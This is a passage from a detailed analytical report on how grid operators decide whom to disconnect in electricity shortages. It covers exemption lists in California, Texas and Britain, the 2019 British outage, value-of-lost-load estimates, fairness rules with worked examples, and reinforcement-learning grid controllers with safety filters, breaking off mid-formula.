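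Lists of essential customers tend to grow. The early list in the CPUC's *Decision No. 91584* left out hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, while the current one covers all hospitals. Southern California Edison's *Essential Use Customer Classification and Priority System for Rotating Outages* now has 13 categories. During California's electricity crisis, nearly 10,000 customers applied for exemption on health and safety grounds by a June 2001 deadline, according to the CPUC. The commission had consultants at Exponent rank businesses' requests by the risk to public health and safety. Households were ineligible, as were businesses that cited only economic loss or inconvenience.

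Every exemption means the feeders left in the rotation spend longer without power. The CPUC therefore described its task as balancing the need for exemptions against the need for a large pool of customers who can be cut.

California and Britain treat backup generators differently when deciding which sites to exempt from cuts. British sites must usually show that they cannot install a generator, or cannot run on one alone, before they qualify. Southern California Edison may refuse to exempt some essential sites that have a generator, but it always exempts hospitals. The British rule keeps more load available for shedding, though the Californian rule is safer when a generator fails to start.

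The CPUC also considered giving households priority in extreme temperatures but declined (chapter 5, *Extreme Temperature*), because undisputed medical evidence indicated that an outage of up to 90 minutes posed a low health risk. The danger typically came after more than two days of heat or eight hours of cold. This was reasonable for rotating outages, but in Texas in February 2021 the outages stopped rotating, and some homes went without power for days in freezing weather. An exemption policy based on short outages also needs a plan for long ones, which the CPUC's reasoning doesn't provide.

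### Gas facilities in Texas after 2021

After the February 2021 emergency, Texas stopped relying on gas companies to apply for protection. Two laws passed that year, Senate Bill 3 and House Bill 3648, required state regulators to designate critical gas facilities themselves. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, now treats specified wells, processing plants, pipelines and storage sites as critical unless it grants an exception. Operators must give electric utilities the information needed to locate these facilities on the network.

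Utilities have to include these facilities in their load-shedding plans, but they have some discretion to choose between gas facilities and other critical customers. Protecting every well would shrink the pool of customers that can be cut, which was already too small to rotate outages in 2021. A gas compressor gets priority over a house because losing the compressor may shut down a power station and cut power to many more houses.

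### Large loads move to the front

Texas has since created a group at the other end of the order. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new customers that use at least 75 MW, mostly data centres. Those that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility curtail them when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders load shedding. Critical gas facilities and some critical industrial sites are exempt. In an emergency, ERCOT can also have utilities tell large customers with backup generators to start them or use less power. The law also requires ERCOT to buy demand reductions from large customers through a competitive process, for use when it expects an emergency.

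The law gives ERCOT several ways to reduce large loads before it has to black out neighbourhoods, but it doesn't automatically put every data centre first. The demand reductions purchased under the law are voluntary, and its load-shedding rule allows large loads to be curtailed without fixing the exact order in which they are cut.

All three reasons for the usual order support this. A company that connects under the new law knows the terms, so it has given a kind of consent, although refusing means having no connection. The harm is often small because many data centres have their own generators. Cutting them is also convenient, since four 75 MW sites with no homes or clinics attached give as much relief as 30 feeders that draw 10 MW each. The weakest point is the cutoff date, because a data centre that connected in 2025 may stay among the ordinary customers while an identical one next door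 that connected later does not.

In January 2026, the board of PJM, Virginia's grid operator, set out a plan under which customers with large new loads would either bring their own generation or accept earlier curtailment.

Size alone is a poor guide to which customers to cut first. In its revised code of April 2026, the UK Government lets data centres apply for protection if they are vital to essential services. One that holds hospital records might get the same priority as water works, while a similar one used to train AI models might be among the best candidates for an early cut. An operator cannot tell the two apart from meter readings, and a single data centre may do both kinds of work.

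### A test on 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, after lightning and the loss of several generators, the frequency of Britain's grid fell below 48.8 Hz and triggered the first of nine stages of automatic load shedding. Relays disconnected 892 MW of net demand and 1.15 million customers, according to Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

This was about 4% of national demand, although the stage was supposed to cut 5%. Some relays had not operated because the frequency barely passed their threshold, and the 5% referred to winter peak demand, which is higher than demand in August. Demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW, which suggests that about 550 MW of small generators disconnected at the same moment. Ofgem did not know exactly why, but the shedding itself was a likely cause. If so, the generation lost through shedding offset more than half of the demand that was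 cut.

Britain's list of protected sites applied to planned rotating outages, not to automatic relays. *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a government and industry review by the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee (E3C), confirmed that the Grid Code did not require companies to protect any group of customers from automatic shedding. Britain also had no agreed definition of an essential service.

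The relays cut off several such services:

- Two hospitals lost their supply, and their backup generators started.
- Newcastle airport lost its supply and had power again within minutes from its own generators.
- Trains on the Wirral line in Merseyside lost traction power, which caused 428 minutes of delay.
- Three London transport stations and at least two rail signalling sites lost supply, with little effect on passengers.
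- A water treatment works lost supply. Elsewhere, booster pumps failed to switch to backup power, which lowered the water pressure for about 3,000 customers.

Ofgem explained that relays switch off whole areas, so distribution companies generally cannot exempt a single building. But the companies chose the areas for the first stage in very different ways, and some had given more thought than others to what the areas contained. In Scotland, customers using 22 MW lost power only because a relay was set incorrectly.

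The worst disruption came from equipment that no relay had disconnected, so a longer list of protected sites would not have prevented it. Twenty-nine trains north of London shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, before load shedding began, and 22 of them needed a technician to restart them. The stranded trains trapped two others. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, and train companies cancelled 371 services completely. An oil refinery's own safety systems shut it down, and it took several weeks to return to full operation.

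The companies involved made voluntary payments for several failings. The owners of the two large generators paid £4.5 million each, and two distribution companies paid £1.5 million between them for reconnecting customers without permission. None of the payments were for cutting off a hospital, because no rule prohibited it.

### What Britain changed

In the *GB power system disruption review terms of reference*, from BEIS (then the energy ministry), the minister asked the review to consider priorities among customers. The review led to further study of the automatic scheme. Ofgem also recommended guidance on essential sites and a possible duty to treat customers fairly during load shedding.

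Scott and Cunningham (2021) reported in *System HILP Event Demand Disconnection (SHEDD)* on a follow-up project for the system operator and a distribution company. They found that distribution companies already considered customers when placing relays, which fits with Ofgem's finding that they did so inconsistently. They advised using the value of lost load, a monetary estimate of an interruption's cost, only to break ties when ranking substations. They also suggested moving relays to lower-voltage equipment so that companies could cut single feeders instead of whole substations, which would take an estimated five to seven years.

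The larger changes came from a separate government review of electricity shortages in 2023. Until then, the Grid Code had forbidden companies to protect critical sites, such as hospitals, when the system operator ordered sudden cuts. National Grid ESO's *Workgroup Report GC0161* (2023) records how the industry removed the ban. The proposer, from the system operator, first wanted to delete a clause against undue discrimination as well. Members pointed out that the operator's licence contained the same duty, and agreed that protecting critical sites was "due discrimination" and so allowed. The workgroup's consultation lasted a week and drew three responses, and all eight voting members supported the change.

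The new rule permits protection where technically feasible but does not require it. It also applies only to cuts the operator orders, so it would not have helped the hospitals that automatic relays disconnected in 2019. A second change, in National Grid ESO's *Draft Final Modification Report GC0162* (2023), altered the timing of cuts between 20% and 40% of demand.

The scheme that Ofgem approved in July 2026 shares the burden more widely. Under the old arrangements, a sudden order disconnected the same groups every time. The new scheme, which needs at least eight hours' warning, sets aside up to 10% of demand for protected sites, keeps 20% for sudden emergencies and rotates the remaining 70% in 14 blocks, usually for three hours each. In a 20% cut lasting a whole day, four of the 14 blocks would be off at any time, so each would lose power for nearly seven hours, whereas previously one group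 could have been off for all 24.

Customers in the 20% reserved for emergencies are exempt from this rotation, but they are disconnected first in a sudden cut. The rotation may include areas that the automatic relays also depend on, which would leave the relays less demand to cut. Ofgem has left this problem to a later review.

### Experts or the public

The case for letting experts decide is strongest when choosing which feeders to cut. An engineer can tell whether a feeder exports solar power, whether cutting it will overload another line, and whether a gas compressor depends on it. A public vote could not keep up as these facts change. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because an attacker could use a map of the feeders whose loss would do the most damage.

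More open procedures could give an even larger advantage to customers who already know how to use them. When California invited applications for exemption, it received thousands, from customers who had strong reason to overstate their needs. The households that would have to take on the extra outages had much less reason to organise, because each exemption added very little to any one household's outages.

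Deciding whether a steelworks should keep power ahead of a person who needs a ventilator at home, or a prison ahead of a care home, requires a judgement about whose harm counts for more, which engineering cannot settle. The people who make these judgements now come mostly from government departments and grid companies. Despite their expertise, a rule against protecting hospitals lasted until 2023. It probably would not have survived so long if the public had known about it.

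A sensible division would let elected or publicly accountable bodies choose the customer categories and limit the exemptions, and let engineers choose the feeders. California comes fairly close to this, because its legislature set the standard and its regulator answers objections in published decisions. Britain publishes its criteria but takes advice on them mainly from the industry. Households have little say in either arrangement. A consumer body with a vote on the panel and money to hire an engineer would probably help them more than another open consultation.

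Regulators could also publish the explanations that European operators already have to give them within 30 days of a manual disconnection, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The people who lost power could then see why the operator chose to cut them off.

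## How the harm is measured and shared

An official who decides whether a steelworks or a row of houses gets priority is comparing two kinds of harm, even if nobody writes the comparison down. Economists make such comparisons using the value of lost load (VOLL), an estimate of what an interruption costs customers, in money per unit of energy. Planners use it mainly to decide how much to spend on preventing outages, but it can also be used to rank feeders for disconnection.

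### Estimating the value of lost load

The most thorough method is a survey. *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), by the consultancy Brattle for the Texas grid operator, asked nearly 3,000 households whether they would pay a one-off fee for a backup service that would spare them a particular outage. Some were then offered a second price, higher if they had accepted the first and lower if they had refused it. About 1,600 businesses instead estimated what each outage would cost them. Brattle divided the average cost by the electricity that customers would have used during the outage.

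| Customers | Cost of a one-hour outage | Average use | VOLL per kWh | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | $7 | 1.8 kW | $4 | 30% |
| Small businesses | $1,268 | 1.9 kW | $667 | 3% |
| Larger businesses | $7,413 | 326 kW | $23 | 67% |
| All of ERCOT | – | – | $36 | 100% |

Small businesses use only 3% of the electricity but account for more than half of the overall average of $36, which has a 95% confidence interval of about $25 to $53. The average includes large factories connected to the transmission network, which utilities rarely disconnect in a shortage. Without these factories, the average rises to $61, which is probably the better figure for judging load shedding. Utility Dive reported that Texas uses the $36 average in planning studies.

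Economists can also look at what customers already spend on generators and batteries. This spending is evidence of how people act, not just what they say, but it provides little information about those who cannot afford the equipment. A cruder method is to divide economic output by electricity use. If a region's firms produce $500 million of output with 100 million kWh, each lost kWh costs $5, assuming that work stops without power and the lost output is never made up.

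Estimates of the value of lost load (VOLL) vary widely between countries. ACER's *Variation in the VOLL in Member States* lists national figures from €7 per kWh in Greece to €69 in the Netherlands. The Dutch are unlikely to need electricity ten times as much as the Greeks, and part of the gap comes from method. For Belgium alone, ACER's *VOLL depending on the approach to assessing it* (2024) gives about €11 from economic output, €13 from what customers would pay to avoid an outage, and €55 from what they would accept as compensation for one. Income limits what customers say they would pay, because that question treats a reliable supply as something they have yet to buy, whereas the compensation question treats it as already theirs. According to ACER (2026), the European Commission has since told the agency to supply VOLL figures itself, and a consultancy is calculating them for every member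 state.

Dividing the cost of an outage by the energy not supplied can also make the worse outage look less harmful. NERA, a consultancy that surveyed British customers for the network companies, estimated an overall value of lost load (VOLL) of about £23 per kWh. It found a lower VOLL in winter than in summer, although customers care more about winter outages, because they use more electricity in winter and the cost is spread over more units. Suppose a household would want £6 to put up with losing 1 kWh in winter and £4 to put up with losing half a kWh in summer. Its VOLL would be £6 per kWh in winter and £8 per kWh in summer, so an operator who relied on VOLL would wrongly think the winter outage did less harm.

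### Deaths, illness and poverty

Poorer households tend to put a lower dollar value on avoiding an outage, which may only mean that they have less money. *ICE Calculator 2.0* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2025), a tool based on surveys by eight US utilities, estimates that a 24-hour outage costs $47 for a household earning under $50,000 a year and $62 for one earning over $150,000. The gap is fairly modest, but the figure should be higher for poorer households, since richer ones can more easily move to a hotel.

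Willingness to pay also hardly reflects dependence on medical equipment. In the Texas survey, households with health needs that require electricity would pay more than others to avoid a short outage. For longer outages, the amounts the two groups would pay converged, even though a longer outage is more likely to drain a ventilator's battery.

Deaths are the largest omission. Texas households would pay an average of about $44 to avoid a three-day outage, though Brattle considers this figure very uncertain. If 4.5 million households had each lost power for three days in February 2021, their combined loss at that rate would have been about $200 million. US agencies use a figure of roughly $10 million per death in cost-benefit analysis. At $10 million each, just half of the 210 or more deaths in that month's storm would come to more than $1 billion.

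Surveys are also a poor guide to long emergencies. Larsen and colleagues did not design their tool for outages that last over 24 hours or cover a wide area. Such outages can close shops and cut off phones even for people who still have power. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that officials planned the Texas outages to last 45 minutes each, so a VOLL for short outages might have seemed adequate beforehand.

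Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025), a consultancy's report for a network company in north-west England, adds ten harms to the value of lost load (VOLL). It estimates that a five-day outage costs a highly vulnerable household with an electric car £2,304, of which VOLL accounts for £835. But it values the health risk from lost heating at only £5 a day, and being unable to cook at £112.50. An average over all vulnerable households probably hides the few who would become seriously ill. The ten harms also do not include the failure of medical equipment at home.

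### Four feeders and a 20 MW cut

Suppose four feeders each draw 10 MW, and an interruption costs their customers $5, $8, $12 and $30 per kWh. The grid is 20 MW short for two hours, so two of the four feeders must be off at any moment. The table shows what each feeder's customers lose under three rules.

| Feeder | Cut the two cheapest | Rotate all four equally | Rotate, sparing the $30 feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
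| $5 per kWh | $100,000 (2 hours) | $50,000 (1 hour) | $67,000 (80 minutes) |
| $8 per kWh | $160,000 (2 hours) | $80,000 (1 hour) | $107,000 (80 minutes) |
| $12 per kWh | 0 | $120,000 (1 hour) | $160,000 (80 minutes) |
| $30 per kWh | 0 | $300,000 (1 hour) | 0 |
| Total | $260,000 | $550,000 | $333,000 |

Equal rotation gives every feeder the same outage time but puts more than half of the loss on one feeder. Sparing that feeder saves $217,000 but leaves each of the other three without power for an extra 20 minutes. The saving is about three quarters of what the operator could save by always cutting the two feeders whose outages cost least.

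If the shortage recurs ten times in a year, the cheapest-first rule leaves the $5 and $8 feeders without power for 20 hours each and never cuts the others. The total of $2.6 million is still the lowest in the table only if the tenth outage does no more harm than the first. A café might survive one lost lunchtime but go out of business after ten. If repeated cuts pushed the cost on the $8 feeder above $12, the operator should cut the $12 feeder instead.

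Payments could fix part of the unfairness. Compared with equal rotation, cutting the two feeders with the lowest outage costs saves customers on the $12 and $30 feeders $420,000 and costs customers on the two cut feeders an extra $130,000. The customers who save could cover that extra loss and still be $290,000 better off. Factories with interruptible contracts are compensated in this way, but households on ordinary feeders usually get little or nothing for being cut first.

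The example uses a constant cost per kWh, which understates the relative cost of rotation. In the Texas survey, a one-hour outage costs a household $7.03 and a two-hour outage costs $11.72. Cutting off two homes for an hour each therefore costs 20% more than cutting off one of them for two hours, and for small businesses the difference is 64%. Rotation is probably safer for health, though, because a home has less time to get cold in a short outage.

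Advance warning reduces harm under any rule for sharing outages. Brattle estimates that it lowers the cost of a one-hour outage by about 45% for small businesses and 23% for homes. But many customers would need at least eight hours' notice, which an operator can give in a predictable shortage but not after a sudden failure.

### Who lost power in Texas

*Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) examines how the large power cuts of February 2021 affected different people. It used satellite images of lights at night to find blackouts in small census areas, and compared them with data on the residents. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the work, the researchers calculated each pixel's average brightness and normal variation over the six months to January 2021, then compared these with its brightness before, during and after the storm.

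Areas with a high share of minority residents had a 47% chance of an outage, compared with 11% in predominantly white areas, according to UMass Amherst, where some of the research was done. Neither income nor closeness to critical infrastructure explained the gap, according to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity*.

Later estimates from night lights are lower, with minority areas 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power as predominantly white ones. Income at first seemed only weakly linked to outages, but in the later estimates richer areas were more likely to lose power. County outage records show differences by race and ethnicity but none by socioeconomic status or medical need. County averages can hide large differences between neighbourhoods, so they are weak evidence that poor or ill people fared no worse. The racial gap appears in all of these data,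 though its size is uncertain.

None of this shows why an area went dark. Carvallo and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the blackouts to transmission disconnections and load shedding that ERCOT triggered, but ice also brought down local lines. A satellite cannot distinguish these causes, and it may record a shop running on its own generator as having power.

A utility can also spread outages unequally without considering who lives where. Suppose a city has 50 feeders in its centre and 50 in its outskirts. The utility protects 30 of the central feeders because they serve hospitals, police stations and water works, but only 10 of the outer ones. It then chooses 24 of the remaining 60 at random to disconnect. On average it cuts 8 central feeders and 16 outer ones, so people in the outskirts are twice as likely to lose power.

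This side effect could plausibly account for a ratio of 1.5, for example if utilities protected 40% of feeders in mainly white areas and 10% elsewhere. It is unlikely to explain the original 47% and 11% by itself, because utilities would have had to protect at least 77% of feeders in mainly white areas, even if they protected none elsewhere. The finding on critical infrastructure also counts against this explanation, but only weakly, because a house beside a hospital can be on a different feeder.

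Only the utilities' switching records could provide evidence of a deliberate choice. Researchers could use them to check whether, among the feeders a utility was free to cut, the residents' race still predicted which ones it chose. Texas did not require utilities to report whom they cut off, according to a spokesman for the state's utility regulator (Energywire, *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, 2021). Discrimination would call for enforcement, but if the disparity is a side effect of protecting hospitals, utilities need feeders they can switch in smaller sections.

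### Adding fairness to the calculation

An operator who wants only the lowest total cost chooses h_i, the hours that feeder i spends disconnected, to

minimise Σ c_i · P_i · h_i, subject to Σ P_i · h_i = E

where c_i is the cost per kWh, P_i is the feeder's demand in kW and E is the energy to be cut. No feeder can be off for longer than the shortage lasts. Researchers add fairness by changing what the operator minimises or by restricting the hours.

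*Fairly Wired* (2025) works towards a "leximin" division of electricity, which makes the worst-off customer as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. The result depends on how the operator measures harm. If it counts hours without power, leximin gives the equal rotation in the table. If it counts money lost, leximin disconnects the $5, $8, $12 and $30 feeders for about 109, 68, 45 and 18 minutes, so that each loses roughly $91,000, for a total of $362,000. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) identifies the lack of a transparent equity indicator as an obstacle to fairer schemes.

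*Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "price of fairness" for the efficiency lost by choosing a fair outcome. As a percentage of the lowest possible cost, this price is 112% for equal rotation, 39% for equal losses and 28% for the rotation that spares the $30 feeder.

Strict fairness limits can make the required cut impossible. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) analyses virtual power plants, in which a company controls many customers' batteries and appliances together. When a fairness limit moves the burden to customers who cannot provide enough, the plant delivers less in total. A virtual power plant can accept that shortfall, but a grid that sheds too little load may collapse. In the four-feeder example, a limit of one hour per feeder barely allows the required cut. If the operator also exempts the $30 feeder,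 the other three can supply an average cut of 15 MW, which is 5 MW short. Any fairness limit on load shedding therefore needs a clause that lets the operator break it.

For shortages that recur, an operator can keep a record of past cuts. *A Stateful Stochastic Allocation Mechanism with Fairness Guarantees for Networked Electricity Systems* (2026) updates each location's record after every interval:

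z_new = (1 − β) · z_old + β · ℓ

Here z is the record, kept between 0 and 1, ℓ is the latest shortfall at that location, and β sets how quickly old shortfalls fade. For the four feeders, suppose β is 0.5, ℓ is 1 for a feeder that is cut and 0 for one that is not, and the operator adds $20 × z to each feeder's cost before choosing the two cheapest. Over six shortages, the operator cuts the $5 feeder five times, the $8 feeder four times, the $12 feeder three times and the $30 feeder never. The average cost per shortage is $310,000, which is 19% above the minimum. The $20 figure is arbitrary, and with a much larger one the operator would eventually cut the $30 feeder too.

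Two papers from 2026 examine similar choices in restoring power after damage. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) shows that fairness has a physical limit, because an area with no intact route to a power source has to wait whatever rule the operator follows. Only faster repairs or a local supply can shorten that wait. The paper's fairness measures count only the total service each area receives, so four one-hour outages score the same as one four-hour outage. This is a serious weakness because someone with a two-hour battery could get through the shorter outages, if the battery recharges between them, but not the longer one.

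*Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) reports that dividing a network into areas with equity in mind restored more load in a given time than dividing it by distance. By the end of a 30-day simulation, cumulative unserved load had fallen to about 2%. Equity does not appear to have slowed restoration here, but division by distance is a simple baseline. The equitable division might have caused more total harm than a plan designed to minimise it.

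### Least total harm, equal chances or priority for the vulnerable

The best argument for minimising total harm is that everyone might agree to it beforehand. A customer who did not know which of the four feeders they would be on could expect an average loss per feeder of $65,000 if the operator cut the two cheapest, compared with $137,500 under equal rotation. But people know where they live. Those on the $5 feeder can see that the operator would cut them off every time, so they have little reason to agree unless someone pays them.

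The rule also depends heavily on the cost estimates. ACER (2024) found that the choice of valuation method alone can change VOLL fivefold. This would not alter the order of the feeders if economists used the same method for every customer, but both US surveys asked households what they would pay and businesses what they would lose. A fivefold error could reverse the order of any two feeders in the example except the $5 and $30 ones. Small businesses also raise a feeder's VOLL sharply. With the Texas figures, it is about $4 for a purely residential feeder and $37 for one with 5% of its load in small businesses. Ranking by VOLL would therefore black out purely residential suburbs first.

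The operator could draw two feeders by lot and keep them off for the full two hours. Because every feeder has the same chance of being drawn, this requires no estimates and leaves nothing to lobby for. The expected cost is $550,000, the same as for equal rotation, but the actual cost could range from $260,000 to $840,000. Rotation also makes the outages themselves equal, which seems better if long outages are dangerous. Both rules are hard to defend if the $30 feeder serves a hospital whose generator has failed.

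Protecting vulnerable people adds little cost when their feeder is already expensive to cut. The choice is harder when a nursing home is on the $5 feeder, because protecting it means cutting the $8 and $12 feeders instead, which raises the cost from $260,000 to $400,000. If a death is valued at $10 million, the extra $140,000 is justified when a two-hour cut to the $5 feeder has more than a 1.4% chance of killing someone. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025) applies a related idea to the shutoffs that utilities use to prevent wildfires, weighting them by an index of social vulnerability. In the four-feeder example, any weight above 2.4 on the $5 feeder would place it after the $12 feeder in the order of cuts. But the index is a neighbourhood average, so it can miss a person on a ventilator who lives in a wealthy area.

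Rotating cuts among all but the extreme case looks like the best of these rules for ordinary use. It achieves most of the available saving without relying on the doubtful ranking of the other three feeders. A record of past cuts would improve it, because every cut falls on the same three feeders, and otherwise no one would be keeping count.

### Switching single homes

These trade-offs arise partly because operators disconnect whole feeders rather than individual homes. *Fair Division Algorithms for Electricity Distribution* (2022) proposes allocating power household by household, using meters that can disconnect a home remotely. Not all smart meters have the switch this requires. About 66% of monitored households in the EU and Norway have a smart meter, according to ACER's *High energy bills and fixed contracts continue to prevail*, although the share is below 20% in several countries.

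Switching off individual homes instead of whole feeders makes it much easier to spare people who depend on medical equipment. At the Texas average of 1.8 kW per home, a 10 MW feeder serves about 5,600 homes. If 1% of them depend on such equipment, sparing those 56 homes means shedding another 0.1 MW elsewhere, compared with 10 MW to spare the whole feeder. Household switching would therefore largely remove the main practical reason for leaving these homes off the protected lists.

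An operator could also draw homes at random from a whole city, which would prevent most of the neighbourhood differences seen in Texas. People without power would have neighbours with heating and a working socket. But the utility would need an accurate register of who is ill, and it could sell exemptions to households that can pay. Commands over a metering network would generally be too slow for under-frequency load shedding, which must act within a fraction of a second. Household switching therefore suits planned rotation, and relays would still cut whole feeders in a sudden emergency.

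Meters and home controllers can also limit a home's supply without cutting it off. *Aashiyana* (2015) describes a system that keeps homes running at reduced power on badly overstretched grids. In the four-feeder example, holding every home to half its usual demand would save the same 20 MW as switching half of them off, and most people could keep their lights and phones on. The equipment cost $317 for a four-room home, or about $1.8 million for a 10 MW feeder of 5,600 homes. Even if the equipment prevented the whole $50,000 loss that equal rotation imposes on the $5 feeder, it would take about 35 shortages to pay for itself. That might take a few weeks where cuts happen daily, but on a grid that sheds load once a decade, batteries for the homes with medical equipment would be a much better use of the money.

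## What AI controllers do in grid emergencies

Regulators, engineers and operators wrote the disconnection orders described so far. Researchers are now training software to choose emergency actions itself. This software also ends up disconnecting loads in a particular order, but nobody may have written that order down.

### How a controller learns to shed load

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning. A program controls a simulated grid, receives a score (the reward) after each action, and adjusts itself to raise the total. After many thousands of simulated emergencies, it has a policy, a rule for turning measurements into actions. Researchers call the method deep reinforcement learning when a neural network represents the policy.

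To train a controller to shed load, designers choose its observations, actions and reward. It might observe the voltage at every substation and choose how much load to cut at each one. The reward penalizes instability and disconnected load. If a short circuit leaves a city's voltage stuck at 80% of normal, the controller can cut a little load, measure again a moment later, and cut more if the voltage is still too low.

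In 2019, Qiuhua Huang and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning to emergency control on small test networks. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues warned in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020) that such controllers usually cannot guarantee safety. They trained one with safety constraints, and in simulations of a standard 39-node network it also handled faults it had not been trained on. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Yue and Wang built the required speed of voltage recovery into the reward and reported that their controller acted sooner and more effectively than a conventional under-voltage relay.

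### How reward weights set a disconnection order

A simple reward for load shedding is

r = −a · B − Σ wₙ · sₙ

B is the amount by which the grid exceeds its limits, and sₙ is the load cut in district n. The designers choose the weights a and wₙ.

Suppose a line is overloaded by 36 MW, and the controller can cut load in any of three districts that use 100 MW each. Cutting a megawatt relieves the line more in some districts than in others because of where they lie on the network.

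| District | Relief per MW cut | Cut needed | Penalty if every weight is 1 | Penalty if the hospital district's weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital district | 0.9 MW | 40 MW | 40 | 80 |
| Suburb | 0.8 MW | 45 MW | 45 | 45 |
| Industrial estate | 0.5 MW | 72 MW | 72 | 72 |

With equal weights, the controller scores highest by cutting the hospital district, where the smallest cut is enough. If the hospital district has a weight of 1.5, cutting the suburb scores better, and at a weight of 2, cutting the industrial estate does too. If the weight a is 1, leaving the line overloaded loses only 36 points, so the controller scores highest by cutting nobody, even though the line may trip. A trained policy only approximates the best score, but training pushes it towards this order of cuts whether or not the designers intended one.

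Weighting all loads equally is an easy default. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for learning algorithms, includes a power-scheduling task that applies the same penalty to unserved load at every node. The layout of the network then determines the order in which loads are shed, even though the equal weights look neutral.

Some rewards omit customers altogether. In one task from *PowerZooJax* (2026), another set of test problems, controllers can curtail customers' demand or shift it to another time. The reward counts only the energy lost in the lines, and a separate cost counts voltages outside the permitted range. Curtailing demand usually reduces losses, which raises the reward. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of controllers that reconfigure the network, lists rewards that measure the state of the equipment rather than who loses power.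 They are based on line loading, energy losses and the number of disconnected lines, often with a large penalty if the grid fails.

Even when a controller is given a deliberate priority order, network limits may keep it from following that order. The controller in *Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (2024) was meant to supply all critical loads before any semi-critical ones, and those before the rest. On a 30-node network, after 600,000 training runs, it supplied most of the critical load but not all of it. When a line reached its limit, the controller sent power by other routes to less important customers. That is sensible if the power cannot reach a critical load such as a hospital anyway, but it means the weights alone do not show the actual order.

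### When the filter's answer is to do nothing

Designers who do not trust a learned policy can add a safety filter, which is software that blocks or changes any proposed action that would break a limit. The filter needs a fallback for when every available action would break at least one limit, which is the situation load shedding is meant for. The controllers below handle this situation in different ways.

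Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a two-level controller in Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator. A learned policy proposes an action, and a filter simulates one step ahead to check whether any line would overload. Malik trained the policy on a 14-node grid, tested it there with forced line outages, and moved it to a larger grid without retraining. Each run lasted at most 200 steps.

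| Grid | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions vetoed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, line outage | Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Small, line outage | Learned policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 24 |
| Small, line outage | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large | Learned policy alone | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Large | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 87% | 12 |

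The two-level controller did much better than the plain policy on the small grid. On the large grid, the plain policy lasted just as long with almost the same line loading, so those results do not support Malik's conclusion that plain reinforcement learning is inadequate.

In the paper's mathematical description, the filter replaces an unsafe proposal with the safe action that changes the fewest controls. If no safe action exists, the filter has no replacement. The appendix describes a simpler rule, in which the filter replaces any vetoed action with no action, without checking whether that is safe. On an overloaded grid, it often is not. This may explain why peak loading averaged 114% on the small grid, even though the filter was supposed to reject any action with predicted loading above 98%. According to the appendix, the controller's only other actions are to disconnect single lines, so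 it cannot reduce demand.

### Handing control back to the old system

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses a decision transformer, a neural network related to those behind language models. The network learns from recordings of an existing controller and predicts the next action that would lead to a requested total reward. Training on recordings avoids trial and error on a live grid, though these recordings came from 12 hours of simulation.

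The controller adjusts the output of 48 generators on a 140-node model of the grid in north-eastern North America. Its baseline is automatic generation control (AGC), the conventional system that corrects generator output as demand changes. A filter checks each proposed adjustment by estimating the new line flows and using a one-machine swing equation to predict frequency over the next second. If frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz, the level at which load shedding begins in the model, or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second, the filter rejects the proposal and AGC takes over.

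The learned controller cut the accumulated control error by more than 99%, but AGC's error was already close to zero. Frequency fell to the same minimum, 59.407 Hz, under both controllers, and the learned one cost about 2% more to run. Shamseldein acknowledges that the simulator balances supply and demand at every step, which holds frequency near 60 Hz whatever the controller does. The test therefore leaves out the problem that under-frequency load shedding was designed to solve.

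Its reward also contains a questionable priority. One term adds line overloads, in megawatts, to voltage errors, measured as a fraction of normal voltage, so overloading a line by 0.1 MW reduces the reward as much as a voltage error 10 percentage points beyond the permitted band. The software may rescale the figures, but the formula shows that the choice of units can easily affect what the controller protects.

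If no generator setting satisfies every limit, the filter rejects the proposal and sends AGC's action instead, without checking it. Shamseldein argues that this keeps the worst case no worse than current practice. This holds for a single decision from the same starting point, but over a longer emergency, AGC would take over a grid that the learned controller had already changed, possibly for the worse. If AGC also fails, the relays have to shed load.

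Automatic generation control (AGC) took over in about 1% of steps under the conditions the policy had trained on. On a version of the grid with its original inertia, which should have been easier to control, the filter rejected 99.9% of the policy's proposals. This is good evidence that the filter can catch an unsuitable policy, but it gives little reason to think the policy adapts to a changing grid.

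Shamseldein also simulated the loss of each of 20 generators and 20 lines. All the generator cases produced a result, but in 19 of the 20 line cases the power-flow program found no solution. Shamseldein attributes this to the test model and the program, which is plausible, but the study provides very little evidence about line failures, which started the disturbances in Ohio and San Diego. The filter also does not check for voltage collapse or for regions of the grid swinging against one another.

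### Relaxing a limit that cannot hold

Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, give the clearest answer to what a filter does when it runs out of safe actions. They use control barrier functions, which *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) had earlier combined with learned emergency control. A barrier function h is positive inside a limit and zero at its edge. For a frequency limit of 0.5 Hz either side of 60 Hz, it can be

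h = 0.5² − (f − 60)²

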